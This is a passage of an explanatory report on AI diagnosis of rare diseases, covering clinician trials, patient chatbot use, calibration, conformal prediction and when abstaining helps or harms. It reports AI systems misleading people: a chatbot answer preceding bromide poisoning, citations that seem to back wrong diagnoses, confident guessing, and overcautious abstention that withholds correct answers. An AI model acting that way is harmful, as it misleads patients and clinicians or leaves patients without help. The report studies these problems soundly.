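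The list significantly helped the less experienced doctors but not the haematologists, who had started from a higher level. After seeing it, the four groups no longer differed significantly, but with seven doctors in each group, this is weak evidence that the generalists had caught up. Adding the reasoning to the list brought no significant further benefit, which weakens the hope that a generalist can use the reasoning to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

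When o1's list lacked the right disease, the doctors' answers usually stayed the same or got worse. Yu and colleagues count these two outcomes together, so their results don't show how many right answers doctors abandoned because of the model. An unchanged answer doesn't indicate harm, since nothing on the list could have improved it. The doctors rated o1 as less useful in these cases, but only after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that they had noticed the error themselves.

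In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that no physician changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one after reading an AI's suggestions. Forty-two orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 written cases, read suggestions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and diagnosed the same cases again that day. Accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.8% among mid-career physicians and from 58.7% to 83.3% among senior ones. Across all 1,680 pairs of before-and-after answers, physicians corrected a wrong diagnosis in 435.

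This result offers only limited reassurance, because the physicians had few chances to be misled. Claude was wrong about only 4 of the 40 cases, and most physicians had already got those four wrong without it. The study also had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from reviewing the same cases a second time.

More surprisingly, the physicians turned down a lot of good advice. They stayed wrong in 437 pairs. Claude's four errors can account for at most 168 of these, so in at least 269 pairs Claude suggested the right disease first and the physician still chose another. A physician who copied Claude's first answer every time would have scored 90%, higher than either group scored with its help.

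*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper about LLMs as a second opinion, describes a similar pattern for diagnosis in general. It cites a randomised trial, published by Everett and colleagues the same year, that compared having the AI give its opinion before or after the doctor. Both approaches improved on conventional resources, but neither clearly beat the AI alone. Doctors who review an LLM's answers evidently remove some errors and add others.

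### Can a generalist catch the error?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan that tested whether doctors notice bad AI advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises the design. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o's advice if they wished. One group received advice without errors, while the other received advice with clinically significant mistakes that the researchers had inserted.

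The physicians offered the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though they had received training and were free to ignore the AI. Only about 70% of participants consulted it, so the average difference between groups probably understates the effect on those who read the mistakes. *AI Consilium* also cites an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not solve the problem.

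These trials show that wrong advice can mislead doctors, but the researchers chose how often the advice was wrong. A dermatology study gives a better idea of the balance between help and harm when the errors are the system's own. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built CORA, an LLM system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone, then could change their answers after seeing CORA's answer and sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

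Physicians were much more likely to abandon a correct answer when CORA's citations seemed to support its wrong one. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where none of the sources seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the questions with persuasive but misleading sources may simply have been harder. But the result fits the concern about DeepRare, which sometimes cites real papers in support of the wrong disease.

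Checking the sources still helped on average. CORA correctly answered 93% of the questions for which most reviewers found a supporting source, compared with 66% of the others. The check works as a rough filter, but it doesn't catch the errors that look best supported.

These physicians all worked in dermatology and were answering questions about the skin. A generalist facing a rare disease is in a weaker position, because she seldom has a right answer of her own to defend. In the RaDaR trial, physicians working from memory were wrong in nearly nine out of ten cases. Aranzazu Viñas, a psychologist who studies how people rely on AI, expects its errors to be harder to detect in rare diseases because the evidence is poorer and the uncertainty higher. Spichak reports that in Viñas's recent study, doctors tended to keep trusting an AI's judgement even after new clinical information showed it was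 wrong.

So a generalist's signature on an AI's diagnosis of a rare disease is usually not a full human check, even if the law considers her able to review the advice. She can still tell whether the system has misread the notes or overlooked a common disease, and whether a proposed test is safe for this child. Amina's paediatrician might never have heard of the transporter deficiency, but she would know that a blood sugar reading taken after breakfast is poor evidence of what happens overnight. But she needs a test to confirm the diagnosis itself.

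### Suspecting a rare disease sooner

So far, we have assumed that someone has already decided to look for a rare disease. AI might save more time by helping someone make that decision sooner, since most of the delay comes before patients reach the right hospital.

Chen and colleagues tried to estimate how much sooner RaDaR could find a patient's disease, using the records of 113 patients at two large Beijing hospitals. They gave RaDaR each patient's record as it stood after each successive visit and asked each time for up to ten possible diseases. They then compared the first visit at which the list included the right disease with the first at which a doctor had suspected it. RaDaR listed the disease at an earlier visit than the doctor for 61% of patients, at the same visit for 26%, and never for 13%.

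On average, RaDaR was ahead by 1.6 visits, or 1.9 months. That is useful for someone with a treatable disease, but short compared with the 46 months these patients had waited on average from their first symptom, 40 of which had passed before they came to either hospital. The lead varied widely. It was more than three months for 13 patients and more than ten months for five.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the benefit could be larger if doctors used RaDaR earlier, in ordinary clinics. This is plausible because most of the delay occurs there, but RaDaR would also have fewer test results to work with. The question remains open because every patient in the study had a confirmed rare disease, and nobody counted the false leads that ten suggestions at every visit would produce in other patients. The 1.9-month figure also holds only if a doctor would have picked the right disease from the list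 and acted on it at once.

ThinkRare, the Canadian algorithm that has led to 21 diagnoses, limits false alarms by using expert-written criteria to flag only a few of the several hundred thousand children whose records it scans. Spichak reports a 70% success rate but doesn't define it. If it means the share of tested children who received a diagnosis, the hospital had tested about 30. Antony, one of the children diagnosed, was ten when he learned that he had Chung-Jansen syndrome, an ultra-rare condition. Testing then showed that his mother and brothers had it too, and the family gained access to school support that they couldn't get before.

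ThinkRare depends on the quality of the records it scans. Alexandre White-Brown, the genetic counsellor who manages the project, acknowledges that the records may be worse for children who are not white or who live in rural areas. The algorithm may therefore have the most trouble finding children in towns like Amina's, who most need to be noticed.

MendelScan also searches health records but, unlike ThinkRare, names the disease a patient may have. *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding* describes 42 MendelScan algorithms, each designed to detect one of 34 diseases. The developers favoured diseases whose signs appear in coded records and for which experts have published diagnostic criteria. A poorly understood disease would be unlikely to meet either requirement.

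Flagging patients also adds work for specialists who are already too few. An older program, PheIndex, flagged 1,088 of 93,154 newborns as possibly having a genetic disorder, according to *An algorithm to identify patients aged 0–3 with rare genetic disorders*. At that rate, South Africa, with roughly a million births a year, would refer about 11,700 children annually, or about 900 new patients for each of its 13 geneticists.

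A patient with suspicious symptoms also has to reach the right department. *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 LLMs on the information available at a first visit for 629 patients with rare diseases. Each model chose one of 30 specialties, and any reasonable choice counted as correct. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 71.4% of the time.

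That score is not as good as it sounds, because the cases came from five collections and one specialty dominated most of them. Neurology was an acceptable answer for 70% of the patients in the largest collection, and ear, nose and throat surgery for 78% in another. Sending every patient to the most common acceptable specialty in their collection, without reading any of the cases, would have scored about 69%.

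The 78 cases Song and colleagues took from published reports are a better test, because the most common specialty was acceptable for only a third of them. The LLMs averaged 59.8% on these cases, while three nurses averaged 49.1% and three computer science graduates with no medical training averaged 45.7%. Six people are too few for firm conclusions about nurses or the public. Still, an LLM seems likely to help somewhat in choosing a department, and using it this way is fairly safe if a wrongly chosen department will refer the patient elsewhere.

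### Clinics with no specialist to call

The largest trials of LLMs in places with few specialists come from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship, and often have no senior colleague to consult. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check their electronic notes in the background. It shows green if all is well, yellow for a moderate concern, and red for a serious one. The clinician must read a red alert before continuing.

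*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. These clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool, as the share of their visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. The proportion of patients who later said they were not feeling better was similar in both groups, at 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without. Employees of Penda and OpenAI carried out the study.

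*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a later randomised trial. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. News reports of a 23% reduction use this adjusted figure.

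An expert panel judged the diagnoses and treatment plans to be better in the AI group. But the panel worked from the notes, which AI Consult is meant to improve, so some of this gain may reflect better notes rather than better care.

The panel reviewed 1,000 of the AI's red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. The panel thought their decision about whether to follow it was unjustified 72% of the time. This looks like the opposite of automation bias. Clinicians can fail as a check on AI by ignoring good advice as well as by following bad advice. One likely reason they resisted the alerts is that an alert in a busy clinic means extra work, whereas an LLM's list of diseases gives an answer to someone looking for one.

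These studies provide very little evidence about rare disease. Neither report gives the number of patients who had one, and 60% of those in the trial had a fever or an infection. If 3.5% of the trial's patients had a rare disease, the lower end of the worldwide estimate, there would have been about 330, most of them probably undiagnosed. A 14-day follow-up could hardly show whether AI Consult had brought any of them closer to a diagnosis that normally takes months or years.

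One case from Penda shows how such a tool might help. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer, thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating too fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The AI only had to flag an abnormal number that a clinician seeing five or six patients an hour had passed over, not recognise a particular disease, and there was a specialist to refer the boy to.

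Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in treatment failures. Even a trial that large would probably include no patients with a given ultra-rare disease.

### Patients and families on their own

A patient who consults a chatbot takes on two of the specialist's jobs, deciding which facts matter and judging the answer. In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how well people do this. They gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some participants used one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

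When given the scenarios directly, the LLMs named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same LLMs named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the people without an LLM.

Participants left out important details when talking to the LLM, and they often didn't include the right condition in their final answer even when the LLM had mentioned it. Small differences in wording also affected the LLM's advice. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but the LLM told only one of them to get emergency help.

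The scenarios did not involve rare diseases, where both problems could be worse. If Amina's mother mentioned the seizures and the unsteadiness but not the improvement after breakfast, a chatbot would have little evidence for ranking the transporter deficiency first. If it listed five diseases, she would be even less able than the paediatrician to choose among them.

Some families may get better results than the participants in the Oxford trial, who were acting out somebody else's illness. The parents of a sick child may have years of test results and a strong motive to keep asking. The trial also used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts. But a higher score on written cases would not by itself show that the gap had closed, because the models in the trial already scored well on those.

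In the best-known success, in 2023, a mother entered details from her son's MRI reports into ChatGPT after he had seen 17 doctors over three years for chronic pain. It suggested tethered cord syndrome, in which surrounding tissue restricts the spinal cord's movement, and a neurosurgeon confirmed the diagnosis. Yu and colleagues point out that the family was working with clinical data from physicians. Some people with POTS also reached a specialist sooner because a chatbot had suggested the condition.

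Doctors have also documented harm. A 2025 case report from Seattle described a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online and took for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and spent three weeks there recovering from bromide poisoning.

Individual cases cannot show whether chatbots help more patients than they harm, because a family that finds the answer after 17 doctors makes the news and one that spends a year pursuing the wrong disease usually doesn't. An important difference between these two cases is that the mother took the chatbot's suggestion to a surgeon who could look at the scans and reject it, while the man acted on the idea himself and nobody examined it until he was ill.

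Yu and colleagues advise against self-diagnosis altogether, because untrained people often describe their symptoms poorly and look for a single definite answer. That advice is sensible for someone who can see a specialist next month, but harder to defend for a family that has no specialist to see, and such families will probably use chatbots anyway. It is much safer for them to ask a chatbot for a test to discuss with a doctor than for a treatment to try. Amina's mother could ask what would distinguish the possible diseases, then ask the paediatrician to measure Amina's blood sugar before breakfast, during an attack. The high-fat diet is the dangerous part, because she could start it that evening without a prescription, using recipes from the internet.

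## Can a system tell when it is out of its depth?

An AI system's confidence usually gives some indication of whether its answer is right, so the system can answer the cases it is surest about and decline the rest (abstention). But its confidence is hardest to trust for the rarest diseases, because there are few past cases to check it against. Some methods come with a statistical guarantee, but these guarantees mostly hold on average across patients, not for each disease.

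Abstention matters most where nobody else will notice an error. Suppose a system gets 20 of 100 cases wrong, and a specialist who reads every answer catches 16 of those errors. If the system abstained on half of those 20 cases, it would prevent about two unnoticed errors with the specialist, and up to ten in a town without one. Amina's paediatrician may not catch many such errors, since physicians using RaDaR were highly confident about most of their wrong answers.

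### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the diagnoses it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) notes that modern neural networks are often overconfident, and that LLMs are harder to assess because they express confidence in their wording as well as in numbers.

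The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers group answers by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the gaps. If a system gives 100 diagnoses with 90% confidence and 60 are right, the gap for that group is 30 percentage points.

Developers can reduce the error using past cases with known answers. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the scores behind the probabilities by a constant chosen to fit those cases. With a constant of 2, two diseases at 90% and 10% would move to 75% and 25%. The order of the diseases stays the same, so the method never corrects a wrong diagnosis. The same constant applies to every patient, so if most of the past cases are common diseases, it will mostly suit those. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes a more elaborate method, which questions the model again about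 its answer and has a second LLM assess the result. On questions about medical images, it reduced calibration error by an average of 40%.

Good calibration alone does not make confidence useful. A system that gave every diagnosis 5% confidence and was right 5% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but a doctor could not use its confidence to choose which answers to trust. For that, the system needs to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

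### How well LLMs judge their medical answers

Jiang and colleagues tested whether models' confidence matched their accuracy on rare diseases, and whether it was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. One of their small open models, with 32 billion parameters, had a calibration error of 42 percentage points for diseases affecting at least 1 person in 100,000 and 73 points for rarer ones. It was badly overconfident about the rarer diseases, ranking the right one first in only 4.3% of cases. But its confidence in those cases was higher for right answers than for wrong ones about 90% of the time. Two smaller models did little better than chance on this second test.

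The method of measuring confidence also matters. Researchers can ask an LLM for a percentage, or they can look at the probability it gave to each word of its answer. For the 32-billion-parameter model, word probabilities worked fairly well as a measure of confidence on the more common diseases, but on the rarer ones, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. A hospital that tested this measure only on the more common diseases could end up with a system that withholds its better answers on the rarer ones.

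A model can also seem cautious on average but be dangerously overconfident in some cases. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found that a model was slightly underconfident overall, typically giving 75–85% confidence in conditions where it was always right. But when signs of moderate Alzheimer-type disease conflicted with signs of depression, it was right in only four of nine trials, with an average confidence of 73%. Nine trials are too few to establish an error rate, but look-alike diseases also caused many of DeepRare's errors, and a confident answer is especially risky when two diseases fit the signs.

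Adapting a model for medicine does not reliably fix the problem. *DDX-TRACE* (2026) tested how models that read images divided their confidence among four possible diagnoses. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, while several open models and models adapted for medicine had negative scores. Even when these models listed a plausible diagnosis, they often gave too much confidence to implausible ones.

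Explicitly allowing a model to abstain can help. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) added an option to abstain to medical multiple-choice questions, and most models then showed more uncertainty. A parent who asks a chatbot "Which disease is this?" does not give it that option. Higher uncertainty is also useful only if it rises more for wrong answers than for right ones. If it rose equally for all answers, the model would be no safer when answering the same number of questions.

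### Answering fewer cases

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage (the share of cases answered) and, if confidence is informative, raises accuracy on the answered cases. Jiang and colleagues measured this for diseases that affect fewer than 1 person in 100,000.

| Right answer ranked first | All patients | Most confident 10% |
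|---|---|---|
| **Jiang and colleagues' phenotype matcher** | 25.6% | 81.0% |
| **Same matcher, stricter correction for leakage** | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| **Exomiser, without DNA** | 13.3% | 29.0% |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning** | 22.4% | Up to about 79% |

The DeepSeek figure is a best case, because the model gave many answers the same confidence and its score falls if the researchers break those ties at random. The matcher's 81% is also uncertain because its disease profiles and test patients overlap. Under every correction for this overlap, its most confident answers were still about two to three times as accurate as its average answer. Abstaining on less confident answers therefore raises accuracy, but a hospital could not tell whether the answers it acted on would be right 81% of the time or 12%.

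For the matcher and Exomiser, confidence is the gap between the scores of the first and second suggestions. The top score alone works much worse because a patient with many recorded findings can score highly on several diseases at once. Subtracting the second score removes most of that shared advantage. Using the matcher's top score instead reduced accuracy among the most confident tenth of cases from 81.0% to 45.8%. Exomiser's top score could not identify a most confident tenth because 228 patients tied for the highest score.

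Letting a model decline cases does not increase the number it can get right. If a model is right about 46 of 1,000 patients and answers only 100 of them, at most 46 of those answers can be right, even if its confidence scores perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on the answered cases therefore cannot exceed overall accuracy divided by coverage, the share of cases the model answers. If a clinic wants half of the first answers to be right at 10% coverage, it needs a model with an overall accuracy of at least 5%, and all eight of the small open models that Jiang and colleagues tested fall below that.

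Answering fewer cases does not always improve accuracy either. In one comparison, the matcher's most confident 2–3% of answers were right 78–82% of the time, no better than its most confident 10%. Confidence is also a less reliable guide when the notes are poor. Removing the most informative 30% of each patient's findings, which are the ones a generalist is most likely to miss, lowered accuracy in the matcher's most confident tenth of answers from 83% to 62%. Removing half lowered it to 40%.

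### Returning every plausible disease

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. Instead of deciding whether to trust the first answer, it returns a list long enough to have a chosen chance of containing the right one. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, set out the standard method. A hospital that wanted a 90% guarantee and had 99 past patients with confirmed diagnoses, none of them in the system's training data, could apply it as follows:

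1. **Score the past cases.** For each patient, take the probability the system gave to the true disease and subtract it from 1. If the true disease got 70%, the score is 0.30, and if it got only 2%, the score is 0.98.
2. **Set a threshold.** Sort the scores from lowest to highest, multiply the number of patients plus one by 0.9, and take the score in that position. Here it is the 90th of the 99 scores, which might be 0.96.
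3. **Return every disease that passes.** For a new patient, list each disease with a score of 0.96 or lower, meaning a probability of at least 4%.

The list then has at least a 90% chance of containing the right disease, provided the new patient resembles the 99 past ones. In that case, the new patient's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions, and in 90 of those it is no higher than the threshold. Even an inaccurate system can meet this guarantee by producing long lists, so the length of a list is a sign of uncertainty. A doctor can act on a list of two diseases but not on one of 200, which is effectively an abstention.

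The guarantee depends on new cases resembling past ones. It can fail if the hospital sets the threshold using patients referred by specialists and then uses the system in a general clinic, where the notes are shorter and the diseases are different. It may also fail if doctors change how they write notes.

*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) also points out that the 90% is an average over all the sets of past patients a hospital might have collected, so an unlucky set can give worse results. With 99 past patients, the true figure for later patients would usually fall between about 83% and 95%.

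### Rare patients and the average guarantee

A system can meet a guarantee that its list of possible diagnoses will include the right disease for 90% of patients, yet still fail most patients with rare diseases. For example, suppose 950 of 1,000 patients have common diseases and 50 have rare ones. If the list includes the right disease for 94% of the first group (893 people) and 14% of the second (seven people), the system meets the guarantee, with 900 of 1,000 patients covered. But 43 of the 50 patients with rare diseases would get a list that omits their disease.

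This also happens with real medical images. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. The lists included the right answer more often than guaranteed for ordinary moles and less often for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, even though the guarantee held overall. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) state in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* that no method can guarantee the right coverage for every kind of case.

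A hospital could instead set a separate threshold for each disease, using only past patients who had it. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) gives the minimum number of patients as 1/α − 1, where α is the permitted error rate. A 90% guarantee needs at least nine past patients with the disease, and a 95% guarantee needs at least 19. With eight patients, the threshold for a 90% guarantee would be the score at position 8.1, rounded up to the ninth. Since there are only eight scores, the method sets no upper limit and includes the disease in every patient's list of possible diagnoses.

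Even nine patients are barely enough, because the threshold is then the highest of their nine scores. A single badly recorded case could set it so high that the disease stays on nearly every patient's list of possible diagnoses.

For rare diseases, the resulting lists would be too long to be useful. Jiang and colleagues' matcher ranks 8,553 diseases, but their collection of more than 10,000 patients covers only 780. Even if each of those 780 had enough patients, more than 7,700 other diseases would appear on every list.

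Some methods group similar diseases and guarantee coverage for each group. But a disease with too few patients to place in a group usually gets the threshold calculated from all patients, which brings back the original problem.

Octadion and colleagues try to predict a threshold for categories that have no past cases. Their method measures how closely each category resembles others inside the trained model, on the theory that crowded categories are harder to tell apart. It estimates how crowding relates to the right threshold in categories with past cases, then uses that relationship to make a cautious correction for the rest. On photographs of everyday objects, this raised coverage of the worst-served category by about 6 percentage points without lengthening the average list. The gain was about 2 points on plants, and there was no gain on a wider collection of species.

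The method might transfer to diseases, but only with its guarantee for the average case. Testing it would also be difficult. Octadion and colleagues found that with fewer than about 35 test cases per category, they could not have demonstrated an improvement even if they had used the right answers to set the thresholds. Diseases known only from case reports average 34 published patients.

### Unusual patients and unknown diseases

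A case may be unfamiliar to a system because the patient is unusual, with uncommon features of a known disease or two diseases at once. The disease itself may also be missing from the system's catalogue, even if each symptom is ordinary.

Developers often look for unfamiliar cases by measuring how much a new case differs from those in the training data. This may detect unusual patients rather than unknown diseases. If Amina had an undescribed disease, for example, her seizures and unsteadiness might not look unusual, so the detector could miss it. It might also flag a child with a well-known disease because her notes mention a serious car accident.

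A patient with an unusual case of a known disease needs a test to confirm it, while a patient with an unknown disease needs researchers to look for similar patients. A doctor who sees only an "unfamiliar case" warning can't tell which of these to pursue.

A phenotype matcher could in principle detect that a disease is missing from its catalogue, because nothing there would match well. But a short record also matches badly. In Jiang and colleagues' matcher, the top score correlated strongly with the number of matching findings (0.93). A low score could therefore mean either that the disease was not in the catalogue or that the doctor had recorded few findings.

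The gap between the top two scores does not reliably show whether the list contains a correct answer, because subtracting one score from the other removes the information about how well the whole list fits. Jiang and colleagues tested this on a search for scientific papers, hiding some papers so that certain searches had no correct result. The gap was better than the top score at showing whether the first result was correct, but it was the worst of three signals at showing whether any correct result remained. In a similar test on matching medical terms to a dictionary, the gap was also a poor guide to whether an entry was missing.

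Neither test involved patients, since everyone in the patient collection had a named disease. Researchers could run an equivalent test with patients by deleting a patient's disease from the catalogue and checking whether the system abstains. Developers could also add "none of these" as a possible diagnosis, but would then have to estimate how common undescribed diseases are and which symptoms they cause.

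New diseases also undermine the statistical guarantees. Jiang and colleagues tried to set a threshold that would keep the error rate below a target, then tested it on diseases absent from the cases used to set it. The error rate exceeded the target in 11–44% of their trials. They estimate that certifying 80% accuracy at 10% coverage would require about 26,600 patients with these rarer diseases, and even then the guarantee would not hold for a clinic that sees a disease none of those patients had.

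### How often leading models guess

The best current evidence on whether leading LLMs decline to answer comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a general test of factual knowledge covering six fields, including health, law and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore roughly measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer.

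In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. If two models each answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, a model with a 4% rate would answer 16 of the remaining 400 wrongly, and a model with a 50% rate would answer 200 wrongly.

Models guess less than they did a year ago. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a guessing rate of 88% for Google's leading model in November 2025. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. These earlier figures come from a version of the test with easier questions, so they are not directly comparable with the latest ones.

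The scoring may encourage this progress. A test that counts only right answers rewards guessing, because a wrong answer scores no worse than a refusal. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts a refusal as zero, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

A low rate on this test does not show that a model will abstain on a rare disease, because recalling a fact is different from deciding whether a set of symptoms fits any known condition. A model may decline to answer about a syndrome whose name it has never encountered, yet answer confidently when Amina's familiar symptoms point to the wrong condition. The rate also doesn't count the questions a cautious model declined but would have answered correctly.

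### The cost of abstaining

If Jiang and colleagues' matcher saw 1,000 patients with these rarer diseases and answered only for the 100 where its confidence was highest, it would be right for about 81 and wrong for about 19, using the more favourable correction. Abstaining on the other 900 would avoid about 725 wrong first suggestions, but would also withhold about 175 correct ones, more than twice as many as it gave. A hospital with geneticists could refer those 900 patients to them and lose little except time. Where there are no specialists, a system that abstains on every hard case can't stand in for them, and the patients it leaves unanswered are the ones who most needed a specialist.

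Abstention can also be unfair to patients whose doctors recorded little. In Jiang and colleagues' sample, the matcher's confidence was high enough for an answer to be endorsed for about a quarter of the patients with more than 15 recorded findings, but for none of the 217 patients with one or two. Yet the first suggestion was right for 19.4% of patients with one or two findings, not much below the 24.0% for those with eight to eleven. The confidence signal therefore mostly excluded patients at an early stage of investigation, including those whom generalists see. Correcting it for the number of findings would reduce accuracy in the most confident tenth from 81.0% to at most 70.7%.

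Doctors may also misread a system's abstention. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when a system withheld its prediction than when they had no system. Some apparently took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A system that abstains should therefore display a message that it could not reach an answer and that this does not make a serious disease less likely.

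Jiang and colleagues propose a milder form of abstention, in which the doctor always sees the full list of possible diseases but the system declines to endorse the first. This keeps the 175 right suggestions visible, but a generalist would still have to pick them out from the wrong ones. The system would help the generalist more if it also identified the missing information that could best separate the leading diseases. With only "seizures" and "unsteadiness" in Amina's record, it could decline to name a disease and ask whether her symptoms change after meals, which her mother could answer without a specialist.

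## If nobody can check, when is acting on an AI's answer better than waiting?

Acting on an AI's unchecked answer makes sense when the treatment is nearly harmless and the disease is dangerous if untreated. It rarely makes sense when the treatment can cause serious harm, unless a test has made the diagnosis much more likely. Many decisions are less clear and depend on how probable the diagnosis is, what other care the patient could get, and whether anyone would notice a mistake.

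### Compared with what?

Supporters of AI in poor and remote areas compare it with the care patients there get now, which may be none. McCoy (2025) quotes the World Bank's vision of "a remote village accessing world-class healthcare thanks to AI diagnostics", and a suggestion by Microsoft and the Novartis Foundation that AI could let poorer countries "leapfrog" richer ones. ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, makes a more careful case in *5 questions to ask of every digital health ai solution design*. It argues that refusing to use AI in poorer countries also does ethical harm, because people there already die from poor care and a shortage of clinicians.

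Critics think this comparison excuses a lower standard for people who are poor or live far from a hospital. ICTworks itself concedes that urgency has become an excuse for spreading tools "that have not earned it". Doctors who treat poor patients object in an essay in The Nation (2026) that people in medicine sometimes ask whether AI works but rarely who benefits most from it. Barnhart (2026), in *Solidarity or Segregation?*, raises the question for American patients, who have been able to connect their medical records to ChatGPT Health since January. Segregation would mean that richer patients see a doctor while poorer ones make do with software.

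The critics' best reply to the supporters is that the alternative to AI is seldom no care at all. In the RaDaR trial, searching the internet without AI more than doubled physicians' accuracy. A remote clinic could also phone a specialist, post a blood sample or send the patient to the city by bus. Almost any tool looks good compared with no care, and a health ministry that accepts that comparison may see less reason to train geneticists. A wrong treatment can also leave a patient worse off than no treatment.

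Supporters can answer that equal standards may increase inequality. If the rules require a specialist to review every AI diagnosis, patients in cities will get both the AI and the specialist, and Amina will get neither. *Who's really in the loop?*, a Lancet article, argues that oversight requiring a person to be always available does not suit clinics in countries where clinicians have very many patients and little time. It therefore proposes giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy AI systems.

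*Will AI Widen or Close the Disparity Gap* (2025) counts AI as a success only if it raises the standard of care for everyone and does not widen the existing gap. These conditions can conflict. A system that helps remote patients a little and city patients a lot meets the first but fails the second. Withholding the system from remote patients for that reason would be hard to justify, but the wider gap would be a good reason to spend more on their clinics.

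Both sides are right about different decisions. A doctor with a sick child in front of her has to compare the AI's suggestion with whatever else she can do that day. A government or company that supplies the system has months to prepare, so urgency doesn't excuse weaker testing, poorer follow-up or less compensation for patients the system harms. It can do some of the checking before any patient arrives, for example by requiring evidence from clinics like those that will use the system.

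### How likely does the disease have to be?

In the 1970s, the American doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probable a disease has to be before treating it does more good than harm. Let *B* be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, *H* the harm of treating someone who doesn't, and *p* the probability of disease. Treatment brings an average benefit of *p* × *B* and an average harm of (1 − *p*) × *H*. These are equal at the threshold *p**:

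*p** = *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*)

In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the same threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + *B*/*H*), which shows that it depends only on the ratio of benefit (*B*) to harm (*H*). Any unit works, as long as it is the same for both.

Yusuf, a hypothetical six-year-old, is in a district hospital with one general doctor and no brain scanner. A few days after a fever, he became confused, his limbs stiffened and he had a seizure. An LLM lists a brain infection as the most likely cause and gives two rarer diseases a 5% probability each.

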